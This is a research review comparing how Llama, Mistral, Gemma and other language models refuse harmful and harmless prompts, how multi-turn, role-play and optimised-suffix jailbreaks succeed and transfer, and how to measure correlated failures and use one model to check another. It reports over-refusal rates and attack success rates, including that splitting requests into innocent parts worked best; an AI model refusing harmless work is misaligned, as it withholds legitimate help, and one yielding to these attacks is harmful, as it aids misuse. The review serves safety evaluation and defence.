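Two models can give unsafe answers to harmful prompts at similar rates but refuse harmless prompts at very different rates. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.16%, a difference of one prompt. Llama refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts, while Qwen refused 0.80%.

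Across all 21 models, how often a model refuses harmless prompts is almost uncorrelated with how often it answers harmful ones (r = −0.032). Among the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, though, those that refuse fewer of the harmless OR-Bench prompts tend to answer more of the harmful ones. Other models do not follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B is low on both rates, and Airavata, a model built for Hindi, is high on both, refusing 40.70% of harmless prompts and answering 11.70% of harmful ones.

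Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal behaviour is more stable within a family than between families, across generations and sizes. Their statistical test covers only a few generations of Llama and Qwen, and the result is not significant (p = 0.07 for harmless prompts and 0.14 for harmful ones). In their own data, refusals vary widely within the Llama family. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell by two thirds from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B refuses almost as few of these prompts as Mistral 7B, and it answers more harmful prompts than any smaller Llama model. A result for one Llama model may therefore not hold for another.

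The rates on harmful prompts are also less certain than the others. Al Hasan and Biswas used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B as judges to label the responses. The over-refusal rates based on each judge's labels correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.990), but the harmful compliance rates correlated only weakly (r = 0.356). For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with the Llama judge and 1.12% with the Qwen judge. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. The table uses the Llama judge's labels, which may reflect the same safety standards as the Llama models it scored.

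One of the researchers then read 50 XSTest responses on which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and with the Qwen judge on 41. These counts should total no more than 50, since a reader can't agree with two conflicting labels. They are possible only if the researcher's check used broader labels than those on which the judges disagreed, for instance "safe" for both refusals and harmless answers. The paper's appendix also reports perfect agreement between the judges on XSTest, which is inconsistent with the 50 disagreements. The human check is therefore weak support for preferring the Llama judge.

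### Requests near the edge of the rules

Mistral 7B differs more clearly from the other two on test suites with many borderline topics. Xie and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on 56 models, including some from all three families, and Mistral 7B complied with about three times as many requests as Llama 3 8B or Gemma 7B. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) likewise reports that version 0.3 of Mistral 7B complied with about 70% of harmful requests.

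How much the families differ depends on the topic. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) ran five models locally: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek R1 32B. He wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven domains of harm and asked each model either to analyse the harm or to help commit it. Each model answered each request three times, at a temperature of 0.7 and without a system prompt. The table gives the percentage of requests for help that received substantial harmful guidance.

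| Model | Human trafficking | Surveillance | Average of seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 52 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 93 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27 | 100 | 57.4 |

Gemma is close to Llama on trafficking and to Mistral on surveillance, so which families look alike depends on the topic a study tests. Still, all three complied far more often on surveillance than on trafficking, as did the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

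Bugaud found that the domain accounted for 36% of the variation in compliance, the scenario within it for 26%, and the model for 15%. The remaining 24% came from models reacting differently to the same scenario, along with chance. The content of a request therefore explained about four times as much of the variation as the model did. This is partly because Bugaud chose domains that ranged from crimes with their own statutes and enforcement agencies to harms with little legal regulation. Still, the models tended to refuse the same requests. When he repeated the test on five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, they complied much less overall, and again most often on scientific fraud and surveillance.

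The gaps between families are harder to interpret. The largest model complied least and the smallest most, so size could explain the order as well as training could. All five models ran with 4-bit quantization. The main judge, Gemma 3 27B, scored its own answers as well as the other models'. Llama 3.3 70B rescored 140 responses and agreed closely with Gemma on whether a model had complied (kappa of 0.90), but that sample left out Llama's own responses. Llama's low compliance rate is therefore based only on Gemma's scores, and no person checked either judge.

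### Newer models

Most of these comparisons used Mistral models from 2023 or 2024. More recent releases are closer to the other families on plain requests. In an informal 2026 test of 30 StrongREJECT prompts, Ministral 3 8B, released in December 2025, refused 77%. A small Mistral model from March 2026 and Mistral Medium 3.5 from May refused 93% to 97%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 26B. With only 30 prompts, each prompt changes the refusal rate by more than 3 points, and the plausible range for Ministral is 59% to 89%.

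The models no longer behaved alike under a simple role-play jailbreak. The jailbreak raised the average harmfulness of the Mistral models' answers to between 0.45 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Llama and Gemma models hardly changed. The two newer Mistral models had caught up on plain requests, scoring 0.03 to 0.04, but they were still as vulnerable to this kind of attack as the older ones.

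### Equal rates, different refusals

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified how each model declined. Their results show how much models with similar refusal rates can differ in the way they refuse. The study cannot compare the three families, however, because its main set includes two Llama models but no Gemma, and the only Mistral model is an early 7B version in the supplementary data.

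Llama 3.1 70B declined 77% of the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 78.5%. On requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal guidance, Llama declined eight of ten and GPT-4o two of ten. On intellectual property, Llama declined six of ten and GPT-4o nine. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals and Llama in none.

By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B refuse in nearly the same style, usually without giving a reason, but at different rates. The features that Li and colleagues counted differ between the two models by only 2.4 points on average, yet the 8B model declined 91.5% of the prompts and the 70B model 77%. On defamation, they declined 83% and 42%. Similar wording, which might suggest similar training, is therefore a poor guide to which requests a model will decline.

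The 16 models agreed most on the worst requests. Their refusal rates ranged from 85% to 100% on prompts about violent crime and from 17% to 100% on defamation. Each category has only 10 to 25 prompts, so the exact percentages are rough, but the difference between the two ranges is too large to come from small samples alone.

### When the models have tools

Models that refuse equally often in conversation can differ when they have tools, which let them act on a request, for instance by sending a message or changing a file. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests from AgentHarm to eight models from five families, including Ministral 3 and Gemma 4. The models simply answered in text in the first condition, could see the tools but were told to reply in prose in the second, and were told to use the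 tools in the third. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in prose | Instructed to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.1 | 67.3 |

In conversation, the refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B differ by less than a point. With instructions to use tools, they differ by 68 points, and Llama 3.1 8B refuses far less often than Ministral, which was the most compliant of the five models in conversation. The gap between the two Llama models also grows, from 5 points to 51. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that refusal rates in conversation are a poor predictor of what a model will do once it can act.

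Part of the drop may come from measuring the two settings differently. In conversation, a small guard model judged the answers. With tools, the researchers checked whether the output contained a call to the harmful function, so a model that tried to comply but produced a faulty call might be counted as a refusal. Such errors would have to be much more common in some model families than in others to explain a gap of 68 points.

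### Attacks over several turns

In November 2025, Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well eight open-weight models resist attacks. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single attack prompts from a private collection. They also ran 499 longer conversations across the models, in which an attacking model adjusted its approach after each reply. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

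| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97 | 92.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33 | 25.86 |

All three models look similar on single prompts. Over several turns, attacks succeeded in about nine out of ten conversations with the Mistral and Llama models, but only about one in four with the Gemma model. Mistral and Llama also had similar weak points. Of the five kinds of attack, breaking a request into innocent-looking parts worked best against both, and persuading the model to comply after a refusal worked least well. Persuasion after a refusal was the most successful attack against Gemma.

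Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma held out better because Google put more emphasis on safety. But size might also explain the result, since the Gemma model has 1 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Llama and 123 billion for Mistral. A very small model might lose track of a long conversation or give answers too poor to count as a success. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help with crimes under US law, provides some evidence against the size explanation. It reports that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model refused 63% to 92% of requests depending on the attack, and that when an attack worked, the model's answers were about as specific as those of larger models. That was a different Gemma model under different attacks, so a fair comparison still needs a Gemma model of similar size to the other two. Chang and colleagues recommend testing several sizes from the same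 family.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the exact rates. Cisco used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, both to run the multi-turn attacks and to judge whether they had succeeded, and it warns that the results may contain errors in both directions. Cisco also sells AI security products, used one of them to carry out the tests, and recommends such products as the remedy.

A second Cisco study shows that models with similar results on single prompts may differ widely over several turns. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 2,006 single prompts each and almost 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total. Single prompts succeeded about 34% of the time against both Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against Nova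 and 88.30% of the time against Grok, the lowest and highest rates of all 15 models.

Models moved both up and down the rankings. The attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% on single prompts to 73.35% over several turns, while the rate for another Amazon model, Nova Lite, fell by 35 points. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate to 43.47%, a bigger difference than that between many developers' models. Conley and Chang chose difficult prompts and did not recheck the labels, so the rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. They also did not test any of the three open-weight families. Even so, the example of Nova and Grok is a reason not to treat the similar single-prompt rates of Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 1B as evidence of similar defences.

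### Where the likeness gathers

The table below shows the percentage of harmful requests or attacks that succeeded on each model in each test. The tests used different judges and model versions, so the rates can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 blatant requests | 0 (3 8B) | 0 (7B) | 0 (2 9B) | 0 |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts | 0 (3 8B) | 14 (7B) | 0 (2 9B) | 14 |
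| AgentHarm in conversation | 6 (3.1 8B) | 28 (Ministral 3 8B) | 7 (4 12B) | 22 |
| SORRY-Bench | 22 (3 8B) | 67 (7B) | 18 (7B) | 49 |
| Seven domains of harm | 16 (3.3 70B) | 57 (Nemo 12B) | 44 (3 27B) | 41 |
| AgentHarm with tools | 90 (3.1 8B) | 55 (Ministral 3 8B) | 22 (4 12B) | 68 |
| Single attack prompts | 17 (3.3 70B) | 22 (Large 2) | 15 (3 1B) | 7 |
| Attacks over several turns | 87 (3.3 70B) | 93 (Large 2) | 26 (3 1B) | 67 |

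Llama and Mistral are most alike in refusing blatant requests and giving in to multi-turn attacks. On borderline requests they differ by 40 points or more, but Cisco's single attack prompts succeed against both at similar rates, well above zero. Gemma also refuses blatant requests. Its results differ from theirs under multi-turn attacks, although its small size makes that difference hard to interpret.

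When attack success rates are very high or very low, some of the similarity between models follows from the rates themselves. If attacks succeed in 93% of conversations with one model and 87% with another, they must succeed against both in at least 80% of cases, and would do so in 81% if the outcomes were independent. An overlap of about 80% is therefore not evidence that the two models are related.

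No two families behave alike on every test. On plain requests, Llama and Gemma usually refuse much more than Mistral. When the models have tools, the small Llama model complies most and Gemma least. Under attacks over several turns, Llama and Mistral both fail, while Gemma resists. This suggests that no single common weakness explains all of these results, since it should make the same models behave alike from test to test.

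## When is agreement between models more than coincidence?

If two models are tested on the same 100 harmful prompts and each complies with 20, they will usually have a few failures in common even if their failures are unrelated. A claim of shared weakness needs more overlap than that, and the choice of prompts must not explain the extra overlap.

Models with equal scores often have different refusal profiles. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested 192 models, including Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, on eight benchmarks of refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness. Among 8,911 pairs of models, they found 41 that a 40-item test could not tell apart by score on any benchmark, and 17 of those pairs combined models from different companies. The median pair among the 41 still differed on 1,052 of about 5,000 items, or about one in five. Some of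 these differences are noise, because each model answered each item only once.

### Agreement expected by chance

If two models comply with shares p and q of the prompts, and their failures are independent, both comply with a share pq and both refuse a share (1 − p)(1 − q). The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

c_exp = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p and q are both 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68. Independent models agree on 68 of the 100 prompts, mostly because both refuse, and they share only 4 failures. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement, c_obs, exceeds this level:

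κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The denominator is the largest possible excess, so kappa is 1 for identical profiles, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The table shows four possible results for two models that each comply with 20 prompts.

| Both comply | Only one complies | Both refuse | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
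| 15 | 10 | 75 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |

Chance alone would produce the 68% agreement here. If the models shared 15 failures, kappa would be 0.69, about what Kaya's results imply for a model and a rounded copy of itself when both had to begin their replies with a compliant opening.

Other versions of kappa use a different chance level. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) recommends Randolph's kappa for measuring agreement among three annotators, because most of the labels in its data fall into one class. With two possible labels, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one half, regardless of how often each label occurs. The two independent models would score (0.68 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.36, so this version is unsuitable for deciding whether two models' failures are related.

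In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used kappa to compare image classifiers with each other and with people, and called this measure "error consistency". They argue that two systems with the same strategy should make errors on the same images, but that making the same errors does not prove a common strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, put a list in the same order by different methods. Similarly, a high kappa between two chat models is compatible with a common cause but does not establish one.

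### How prompt difficulty raises kappa

Kappa corrects for the models' overall compliance rates but not for differences between prompts. Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts are borderline and each model complies with each of them with probability 0.9. The other 80 are blatant, and each model complies with each of those with probability 0.025. Each model then complies with about 20 prompts, 18 borderline and 2 blatant. If every decision is independent, the models both comply with 20 × 0.9² + 80 × 0.025², or about 16, of the same prompts. They agree on 92.5% of prompts, and kappa is about 0.77.

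This kappa is higher than that of the pair with 15 shared failures, although neither model's decision on a prompt tells us anything about the other's once we know how difficult the prompt is. For two models with the same probability p_j of complying with each prompt j, the expected value is

κ = variance of p_j / [p(1 − p)],

where p is the average of the p_j. In the example this is 0.1225 / 0.16. Kappa is then the share of the variation in compliance that comes from the prompts. Prompts can account for a large share in practice. Bugaud attributed 62% of the variation in his results to the domain of harm and the scenario, so on a suite like his, a kappa of around 0.6 between two models would not be surprising.

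The same calculation applies to two runs of a single model, provided its responses vary from run to run. A model with these probabilities would also have a kappa of about 0.77 with itself, so two models that match this closely are as alike on the suite as one model can be to itself. We can't tell from their responses alone whether the prompts or the models cause the agreement. That requires evidence from other models or from people.

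Software engineers had a similar problem when they tried to make systems more reliable by running several independently written programs and comparing the results. Eckhardt and Lee argued that such programs may not fail independently, because programmers working from one specification tend to misread the same ambiguous parts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote a program to the same specification without communicating. Their programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, and a few kinds of fault accounted for most of the joint failures. For chat models, the developers' similar lists of prohibited uses could have the same effect as a shared specification.

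### A flaw in the suite or the shared weakness itself?

Whether common difficulty is a nuisance depends on why the borderline prompts are borderline. Some may be harmless, like those Chouldechova and colleagues found in one suite, in which case the overlap comes from a flaw in the suite. Others may ask for something that several developers have decided to allow, and the overlap then reflects similar policies.

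A third possibility is that all the developers forbid the request and anyone would recognise it as harmful, yet most models comply. In that case the difficulty is the shared weakness, and adjusting for it would remove the overlap the researcher is looking for.

The statistics alone cannot distinguish these cases. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that a prompt's estimated difficulty is relative to the models tested. If all those models share a blind spot, the prompts it affects are simply rated as difficult.

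Comparing models with people can help show whether the models agree because they share a weakness or because the prompts are hard. Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.71 between two image classifiers and 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between either classifier and people. The images that were hard for the classifiers were therefore mostly different from those that were hard for people, so much of the difficulty came from the classifiers rather than the images. For refusals, researchers could ask people to apply each developer's policy to every prompt. The models share a weakness if most of them comply with prompts that people easily agree they should refuse. If people disagree about a prompt too, the prompt or the policy is unclear.

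The seven models in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* show both general and family-specific overlap. Of 6,000 prompts, 509 made at least one model fail. Most of these affected only a few models, but 18 made all seven fail. Chance cannot explain the 18. No model failed on more than 509 prompts, or 8.5%, and even if all seven had failed that often, independent failures would coincide on only about 0.0002 prompts (6,000 × 0.085⁷). These 18 prompts may be hard for models in general.

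All three Gemma models failed on another 43 prompts that the four models from other families handled. By the same generous calculation, chance would make three models fail together on at most 4 prompts. General difficulty is also a poor explanation, because it would probably have affected the other models too. Something common to the Gemma models must be responsible, whether a weakness or a more permissive policy. This is good evidence of similarity within a family, but not of a weakness shared between companies.

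### Adjusting for difficulty

The simplest adjustment is to group the prompts by how many other models refuse them and calculate kappa within each group. In the example, kappa is 0 for both the 20 borderline prompts and the 80 blatant ones. The count has to leave out the two models being compared, because their shared failures would otherwise make the prompts look difficult, and the adjustment would then attribute those failures to difficulty.

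An alternative is to replace the chance level. For each prompt, a researcher can count how often two different models from a larger pool agree with each other, and use the average over all prompts as the expected agreement. If typical pairs agree on 92.5% of the prompts, as in the example, the adjusted measure is

κ_adj = (c_obs − 0.925) / (1 − 0.925).

Two models that share 15 of their 20 failures agree on 90% of the prompts but have an adjusted kappa of −0.33, which means they are less alike than a typical pair. If they share 19 failures, they agree on 98% and their adjusted kappa is 0.73. The ordinary kappa measures how much the failures coincide, while the adjusted kappa measures whether two models are more alike than chat models in general.

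The adjusted measure works best when the pair has about the same overall rate as the pool. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, can allow for differences in rate. Both Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues give the probability that a model responds safely to prompt j as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ − b_j))).

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, b_j is the difficulty of the prompt, and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. With a_j = 1 and θ = 0, difficulty is 2.2 for the borderline prompts in the example and −3.7 for the blatant ones. A stricter model with θ = 2 would comply with about 55% of the borderline prompts and almost none of the blatant ones. After estimating these values, a researcher can calculate the expected agreement between any two models from their probabilities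 of responding safely to each prompt.

Showing that agreement between models is more than coincidence takes far more than three models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their apparent ability to separate models. Adding statistical constraints against extreme estimates raised this to 68%, which still leaves considerable uncertainty about individual prompts.

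A single scale of difficulty may also not be enough. One underlying trait explained 47% of the variation in the models' results across the eight benchmarks, and three traits explained 77%. Models that scored well on HarmBench usually scored well on SORRY-Bench too, and tended to refuse more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to this strictness. If a researcher pools several benchmarks and adjusts for only one trait, two models may still look specially related because they share another trait.

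### Few prompts and few failures

Even the compliance rates are uncertain when the prompt suite is small. If a model complies with 10 of 50 prompts, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 11% to 33%, so two models that both score 20% could have quite different true rates.

The overlap between two models' failures is even less certain. If two unrelated models each comply with 20 of 100 prompts, they will share between 1 and 7 failures more than 95% of the time, giving a kappa between −0.19 and 0.19. If each complies with 10 of 50, they will share 4 or more about one time in ten, giving a kappa of at least 0.25. Geirhos and colleagues recommend simulating independent decision makers to find the range expected by chance, because an older formula that is still widely used to calculate it is wrong.

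Kappa is also unreliable when models refuse nearly everything. If both refuse every prompt, as the models in *TriEval* reportedly did, observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If two models each fail to refuse 3 of 100 prompts, kappa is −0.03 when they share no failures and 0.31 when they share one. A single prompt, or a single error by the judge, can therefore change the result from no relation to an apparently moderate one.

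Many models score near the ceiling on several well-known suites. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts in their version of the Anthropic Red Team suite, and 19 of the 77 passed the same threshold on HarmBench. No model scored that high on AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 detailed categories of risk. Item response theory can still rank models near the ceiling, but it cannot make up for the lack of failures to compare, since a model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 prompts has failed only once.

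Researchers who want to rank models can discard the prompts that every model refuses, since only disagreements affect the order. But choosing which prompts to discard from the results of the two models being compared would ruin a test of overlap. In the worked example, removing the 64 prompts that both independent models refuse leaves 36. The models agree on only 4 of those, and kappa falls from 0 to −0.80. Any selection should therefore rely on other models' results.

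Unequal refusal rates also limit kappa. On the cyber-related prompts described earlier, Mistral Large 4 refused 97% and Gemma 4 31B refused 84%. Even if the Gemma model failed on every prompt that the Mistral model failed on, kappa could not exceed 0.28. When the rates differ this much, it is more useful to compare the other model's failure rate on the prompts the stricter model failed on with its failure rate on all prompts.

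### From right and wrong answers to refusals

Error consistency needs a correct answer for every item. In a suite of purely harmful prompts, the correct response is always to refuse, so kappa is the same for refusals and errors. The two values differ when the suite also contains harmless prompts. Suppose two models each comply with 20 of 100 harmful prompts and refuse 5 of 100 harmless ones, and their errors are independent of each other. Kappa for their decisions to refuse or comply is 0.58, because both models can usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Kappa for their errors is only 0.05. Researchers making claims about shared weaknesses should therefore compare errors, or analyze the harmful and harmless prompts separately.

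The correct response also depends on whose policy applies. An image of a dog has one right label, but a request for a violent story may break one developer's rules and not another's. Researchers can either judge each model by its own developer's policy or limit the comparison to requests that all the developers forbid.

Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that counts them as disagreement. For each multiple-choice question, it takes the probability that each model assigns to each option and calculates how likely two answers drawn from the models are to match. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is

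c_exp = p̄q̄ + (1 − p̄)(1 − q̄)m,

where p̄ and q̄ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). CAPA then uses the same formula as kappa. This corrects for accuracy, which matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions simply by both being right.

With only two outcomes, refusing and complying, m is 1. If the researcher has labels but no probabilities, CAPA is identical to error consistency, as Goel and colleagues prove. Probabilities are still useful, and researchers can estimate them from repeated responses to each prompt.

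Researchers would need more than one category of failure to use CAPA's distinction between wrong answers. Li and colleagues, for example, separated full compliance, at 17% of responses to harmful prompts, from partial compliance, at 4%. Under CAPA's assumption that wrong answers spread evenly over the options, two failures would fall in the same category half the time by chance. At the rates Li and colleagues found, they would do so 69% of the time. A version of CAPA for refusals should therefore use the observed frequency of each category.

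### Correlated errors in question answering

The largest studies of whether language models fail alike measure question answering, not refusals. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs.

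On Helm, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

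Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from different companies may therefore not have been developed separately.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how several characteristics relate to agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture 7.6. With these held constant, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm, where a shared developer added only 2.2. For the résumé ratings, the measure was how closely two models' departures from human ratings correlated. Accuracy again had a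 clear effect, but the effect of a shared developer was not statistically significant.

The effect of accuracy could mean that the best models are converging on the same flaws. It could also arise because accurate models get the easy questions right, so their errors are mostly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how hard a question is or how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

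Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the trend. Even so, this result does not show how much of the similarity at a given level of accuracy comes from some questions being harder than others.

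Correlated errors can also distort scores when one model judges another. In the Helm data, every judge that Kim and colleagues tried overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. The judge relied on its own answers, so it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, missing all 20 that the judge misses. If they give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the judge scores the model at 72% instead of 60%. Goel and colleagues found that judges from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

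A study from September 2026 deals with part of the problem of tempting answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten question-answering benchmarks, with five responses from each model to every question. They took all pairings of responses in which at least one model was wrong, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. For two models with error rates p and q, the rate they expected by chance was

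[pq / (p + q − pq)] × h.

The first factor is the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. The second, h, is how often wrong responses from the other 36 models match on the same question, averaged over the questions. If nearly every model that fails gives the same wrong answer, h is high, and two models need to agree more often before their agreement counts as unusual.

Agreement remained above this stricter chance level, averaging about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Tieman and Markou also tested whether the structure of the models' ordinary text could predict this agreement. They measured how much one model's responses to open-ended prompts helped a compression program shorten another's, after removing the effect of how often each byte occurred. Corrected agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar text to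 0.086 among the least similar. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 between textual difference and shared failure.

Their correction allows for how attractive each wrong answer is, but not for how hard each question is, because the first factor uses only overall error rates and assumes that errors fall independently across questions. This gap is more serious for refusals, where compliance is the only kind of failure, so h is always 1 and the adjustment disappears. The two models in the difficulty example, whose decisions are independent on every prompt, would still score 0.64. The idea of using other models' responses to set the chance level is worth borrowing, as in the adjusted kappa above.

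The question-answering results make correlated failures in refusal plausible, since they involve many of the same models and training methods, but they do not measure how strong that correlation is.

### A second model as a check

Overlap matters directly when an operator uses one model to check another. Suppose a service releases model A's answer only if model B, given the same prompt, would also comply. Each model alone complies with 20 of the 100 harmful prompts. If their failures are independent, the combination lets through 4. If they share 15 failures, it lets through 15, and the second model has prevented only a quarter of the harmful answers. In the example with borderline prompts, about 16 get through. These answers get through whether the overlap comes from prompt difficulty or a common flaw, so the operator should use the raw count of shared failures, without adjusting for difficulty.

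The best checker may not be the model with the highest refusal rate. A model that complies with 30 of the prompts, only 6 of which A also complies with, is a better check than one that complies with 20, 15 of which A also complies with. Refusals of harmless prompts matter too, because the service withholds an answer whenever either model refuses. If each model refuses 5 of 100 harmless prompts, users lose about 10 answers when the refusals are independent and only 5 when they coincide. An ideal checker would fail on different harmful prompts from A but refuse the same harmless ones.

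Adding more checkers helps much less when their failures overlap. A third independent model with the same failure rate would reduce the 4 remaining harmful answers to about 1. In the example with borderline prompts, a third model would reduce 16 to about 15. Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect when they simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose randomly and independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly picked language model to rank the résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuitable, just as some prompts may be hard for every model.

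The failures recorded in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* suggest that mixing model families can still be worthwhile. A check that required all three Gemma models to comply would have let through at least 61 of the 6,000 prompts (the 43 that defeated only Gemma models and the 18 that defeated all seven models). Requiring the other four models to comply as well would have cut this to 18. These figures describe a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker can keep rewriting a request until it defeats every model in the check. How hard that is depends on whether jailbreaks transfer between models.

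## Does a jailbreak that works on one model work on the others?

A transfer test shows whether two models fail on the same inputs, which equal refusal rates do not. Researchers take a jailbreak that works on one model, the source, and send exactly the same text to another, the target, to see whether it complies too. The test also avoids a problem with plain requests, which two models may both answer because their developers allow the same things. When a model refuses a plain request but answers the altered version, its developer probably wanted it to refuse both.

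A raw transfer rate can still mislead, because unrelated failures also overlap. If 20% of all jailbreak attempts work on the target, about 20% of those that work on the source will transfer by chance, so only a clearly higher rate suggests a shared weakness. Researchers also have to account for requests the target would have answered without a jailbreak. Mistral 7B complied with most of the plain requests in SORRY-Bench, so a jailbreak that had no effect could seem to transfer to it.

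### Optimised suffixes

Much of the interest in transfer goes back to the 2023 paper that introduced AdvBench. Zou, Wang and colleagues ran the GCG search on Vicuna and Guanaco, both derived from Llama. The search produced suffixes, mostly meaningless strings placed after a harmful request, and they reported that these also worked on closed models not used in the search. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) puts the effect of suffixes found on Vicuna at around 24% for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. The 2023 result led many researchers to believe that such suffixes work on almost any model.

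Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested on 13 open models whether adversarial suffixes transfer from one model to another. They repeated the search for suffixes on three sets of source models that had worked well for Zou's group, and measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate above that of the plain request. Some suffixes worked on Guanaco 7B and on MPT 7B, a model unrelated to Llama. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase was zero. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

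The two studies are compatible. Zou's group judged responses with a list of refusal phrases, while Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard and a less repetitive selection of prompts. Meade and colleagues also added preference-trained open models, which resisted most. They claim only that GCG fails to find transferable suffixes reliably, not that none exist. They later gave the paper a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

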